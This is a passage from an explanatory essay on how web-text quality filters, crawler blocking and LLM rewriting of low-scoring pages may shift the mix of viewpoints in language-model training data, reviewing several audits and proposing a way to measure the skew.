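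These gaps are large, but they don't show which opinions the corpus lost. Pages for and against sex education would probably both contain the word "sex," so the list would exclude both. But one side of a debate could still use blocked words more often than the other. For instance, the list could exclude a page that quotes abuse in order to object to it, but keep a page that calls the problem exaggerated without using the blocked words.

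### Who the authors are

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages on 10.3 million websites to find out who had written the sites. They then ran one other page from each site through ten filters, six that assessed quality and four that checked whether the page was in English.

The results for quality depended heavily on the reference text. When the researchers kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, three classifiers trained partly or wholly on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia kept 27% to 32% of pages from news and media sites. The same classifiers gave low scores to sites about homes and real estate. Even two filters based on Wikipedia, a classifier and a perplexity score, ranked topics quite differently, with a correlation of only 0.38.

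The perplexity filter's top 10% included 19% of all pages from sites about God and church, nearly twice the average. The strictest setting of one English detector kept 32% of pages by people who called themselves Christian. Simple rules from the language model Gopher removed 16% of pages by self-described atheists, compared with 26% of pages by individuals in general.

These figures come from different filters, so they don't show whether any one filter changes the ratio of Christians to atheists. Developers also set English detectors to keep far more than the top 10% of pages. The author's identity is only a rough clue to the position a page takes, since an atheist's page may be about gardening.

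Nearly all the filters favored individuals over organizations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organizations can pay editors. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Opinions expressed mostly on personal blogs may therefore survive these filters better than those found mostly on campaign groups' short pages.

Wettig and colleagues ran the same kind of audit on QuRating, sampling 10% of the *AboutMe* pages at their preferred setting. A neutral method would keep 10% of every group. Selecting for educational value kept 16% of pages from sites about research and universities but 6% of those from sites about women's fashion. Selecting for required expertise kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral researchers and 6% of those by women who described themselves as "mommy." The gaps grew much larger when they took the highest-scoring pages instead of sampling,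 as expected from the bell-curve example.

A debate about vaccines or schools might draw arguments from both researchers and parents. If the two groups tend to hold different views, selecting for expertise would shift the training data toward the researchers' position. Many people would want that on a medical question, but it is harder to defend on a question about how to raise children.

### A newer audit, mostly of older filters

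Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages that Common Crawl released in August 2024 and counted how many mentions of well-known people each filter removed. Five filters target harmful text, using word lists or classifiers. The other two are GPT-3-style quality classifiers, one trained on Wikipedia and one on an open copy of WebText, a collection of pages popular on Reddit. The last column below applies the pass-rate formula to the study's counts for Western women and men.

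| Filter | Men's mentions removed | Women's mentions removed | Ratio of women to men multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.98 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.99 |
| Quality, likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 1.03 |
| Quality, likeness to WebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 1.21 |

Most of the filters for harmful text that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested remove women at higher rates than men. They stress this result, but these filters remove so little that the overall balance between women and men hardly changes. The WebText classifier has a much larger effect, and it removes men at higher rates than women.

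The quality classifiers also did little to remove harmful text. The WebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so it raised the share of harmful sentences by about a quarter. This may be because news and opinion writing resembles WebText and often covers crime, war and prejudice, though the study didn't test this.

This audit doesn't measure viewpoints either, because a page that names a politician may praise or attack her. It also didn't include the classifiers behind DCLM or FineWeb-Edu. Outsiders can test only the filters that developers describe in enough detail to rebuild, and these are becoming rarer. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones usually describe their data filtering only in general terms.

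### Text that never reaches the filter

The mix of viewpoints can also change before any filtering. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined these files on 3,668 news sites that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning and accuracy. The table shows how many of the sites blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI.

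| Type of outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

GPTBot is allowed to collect text from 42.0% of the neutral outlets, 80.4% of the left-leaning ones and 95.9% of the right-leaning ones. Among the outlets available to it, these restrictions reduce the ratio of neutral to right-leaning outlets by more than half and the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning outlets by about 16%. They also reduce the ratio of highly accurate to inaccurate outlets by more than half.

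The shift from left to right is less certain than the shift away from the center. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified about 15,200 sites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter. By this measure, 18.5% of sites with a balanced audience blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly left-leaning sites and 7.0% of strongly right-leaning ones.

These percentages also count outlets rather than articles, and a large newspaper publishes far more text than a small partisan site. Some publishers, including *The Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, block most AI crawlers but allow OpenAI's under licensing agreements. Older corpora may still contain pages collected before the restrictions.

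The researchers looked for a matching change in FineWeb, which depends on Common Crawl's crawler. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of its tokens from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They also report much larger increases using other comparisons, so the size of the change is unclear. They don't claim that the blocking caused the increase.

A filter's quality scores might not reveal a loss of careful news reports, because a classifier that selects teaching material can't measure whether such reports are missing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb text passing FineWeb-Edu's cut-off rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterward, so the corpus was improving by that measure.

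### Could the skew reflect real differences in quality?

Unequal pass rates don't prove that a filter is unfair. If one side's texts contain more errors or worse reasoning, even a perfect filter would remove a larger share of them. In the example of 150 and 100 texts, the filter would still leave 15 and 8 if "formal" were replaced with "cogent", so those totals alone can't show whether it selected for style or for reasoning. If it selected for reasoning, equalizing the pass rates would mean keeping weaker arguments from one side or discarding stronger ones from the other.

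This defense depends on the scores tracking accuracy or reasoning. Gururangan and colleagues tested GPT-3's filter on about 17,600 articles from news outlets that others had rated as reliable or unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores between the two groups. The ratings applied to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish accurate articles, but a filter that tracked accuracy at all well should have shown some difference.

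They also scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language, each giving the writer's view on a set question. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades, but the examiners were grading English as well as argument, so the grades aren't a clean measure of reasoning. The filter's scores depended far more on the question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. The travel question invites personal stories, which may explain part of the gap.

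Literary prizes didn't predict the filter's scores either. Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama scored lower than amateur fan fiction. Not resembling Wikipedia doesn't make a poem worse, and the same could be said of many arguments.

On this evidence, the defense doesn't work for GPT-3's filter. It could work better for a filter that rewards clear explanation or one that assesses whether claims are true. But even training a model to recognize truth can have political side effects, as Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*.

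The researchers trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using three sizes of Pythia, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The statements came from four datasets covering common misconceptions, Wikipedia facts, school science and basic facts about the world. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic.

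Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gap usually grew with model size. Very little of the training data was political, and the researchers had removed the political content they found.

The models' political lean doesn't follow established science very closely. Greater accuracy could explain why left-leaning statements scored higher on a topic like climate change, where one side more often agrees with the science. But according to the paper's regression, their advantage was only about 0.07 on climate change, compared with 0.23 on labor unions, on the models' own scale. Right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes, and about 0.15 higher on the death penalty. People disagree about unions and executions partly because they have different values, so facts alone can't settle those disagreements.

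The models might instead have learned a style, since true statements in the training data could resemble left-leaning statements in wording, for example by using fewer negations. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler program that responds only to short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on one of the four datasets, the basic facts that other language models had written, but not on the other three. A large model could still pick up subtler patterns, or associations between factual writing and political positions that it had learned in pretraining. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so quirks in its writing could have affected one side's statements more than the other's. The paper doesn't establish what caused the lean.

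These were reward models scoring single statements, not filters scoring web pages. Still, the result suggests that a filter trained on uncontroversial facts to select for truth could favor one side on questions of value. Measuring its accuracy on factual statements wouldn't reveal this.

### Measuring the skew directly

None of these audits labels documents by their position on a contested question and then compares the mix of positions before and after filtering. Ceron and colleagues' comparison of finished corpora doesn't do this either.

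The measurement needn't be expensive, since it doesn't require training a language model on the filtered pages. Researchers could take unfiltered pages about a few political and religious questions, label each page's position, have people rate how well it argues, and run the pages through several filters. Comparing pass rates for equally well-argued pages on opposite sides would then show whether a filter favors one side unfairly or only because that side's pages are better reasoned.

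The samples would have to be fairly large. If 10% of 1,000 pages on one side and 8% of 1,000 on the other passed the filter, the estimated ratio of pass rates would be 1.25, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.94 to 1.65. With 10,000 pages on each side, the interval would narrow to between 1.14 and 1.37. Random mistakes in labeling positions would usually make a real skew look smaller, because each group would contain some pages from the other side.

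### Rewriting weak text instead of removing it

Developers can also have a language model rewrite low-scoring pages and keep the new versions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on FineWeb pages. It called pages low-quality if FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored them 0 or 1, and high-quality if the classifier scored them 4 or 5. The researchers trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks.

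| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low-quality pages | 8.83 |
| High-quality pages | 11.82 |
| Half high-quality pages, half low-quality pages rewritten as tutorials | 12.99 |

Replacing half of the good pages with rewritten versions of bad ones therefore improved the scores. The benchmarks covered areas such as general knowledge, reading and math, and none measured the opinions a model states.

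In principle, rewriting could avoid viewpoint skew altogether. If every text keeps its position, both pass rates are 100% and the ratio doesn't change. If some texts lose their position, the formula still applies, but the pass rate is replaced by the share of texts that keep their position.

Whether a position survives rewriting probably depends on the new format. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results from turning pages into tutorials, lists of questions and answers, tables and math problems. Letter (a) would make a decent math problem about braking distances, but the problem might not mention that the city should lower its speed limit. Letter (c) has no figures except the speeds, so the model would have to invent some or choose another subject. Rewriting would remove different things from arguments based on numbers than from those based on experience, which could introduce another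 skew.

When the instruction is to improve an argument, models stay much closer to the original. Huber and Niklaus had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rewrite essays and short texts, read ten of the rewrites from each dataset, and concluded that the meaning was largely unchanged. They had worried that the model's tendency toward positive wording might turn an argument against something into one for it, but on the English texts it mostly moved the tone toward neutral. They didn't measure each text's position before and after, so they could have missed occasional reversals.

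Rewriting a text in a more neutral tone changes what a model learns from it. An angry letter and a mild one may support the same policy, but they differ in how strongly the writer supports it. If one side of a debate is angrier, neutral rewriting would weaken that side's arguments more, even if it kept every position.

The model did much less to fix the reasoning. One student essay claimed that GPS trackers can confuse self-driving cars and make them drive down stairs. The rewritten version kept this odd claim without explaining it. Where the original cited references, the model sometimes added invented ones. Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which still preferred the rewritten text 79% of the time on average, though they agreed with each other on only about 66% of the texts.

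The number of sentences that gave reasons also fell, by about 2.5 to 9 per text in the longer essays, while the number making ordinary claims hardly changed. Huber and Niklaus attribute this to the model merging sentences, which would leave the reasons in place. Their method labels whole sentences and is right about 77% of the time, so they can't rule out that some reasons disappeared.

This kind of rewriting would turn letter (d) into something very like letter (c). It would improve the spelling and tone but keep the position, and the letter would still judge all the city's drivers by one man on Mill Lane. That could be worse than leaving the letter alone, because when Li and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, the models tended to favor facts from correctly spelled text.

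A rewriter that recognized the fallacy could flag or remove it, but developers have reason to use small models, which are cheaper to run. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from rewriters with more than about 1 billion parameters, and used one with 1.7 billion to produce 486 billion tokens. A model of that size can turn a page into a tutorial, but it probably can't spot fallacies reliably, since even much larger models were unreliable at this in *ArgBench*.
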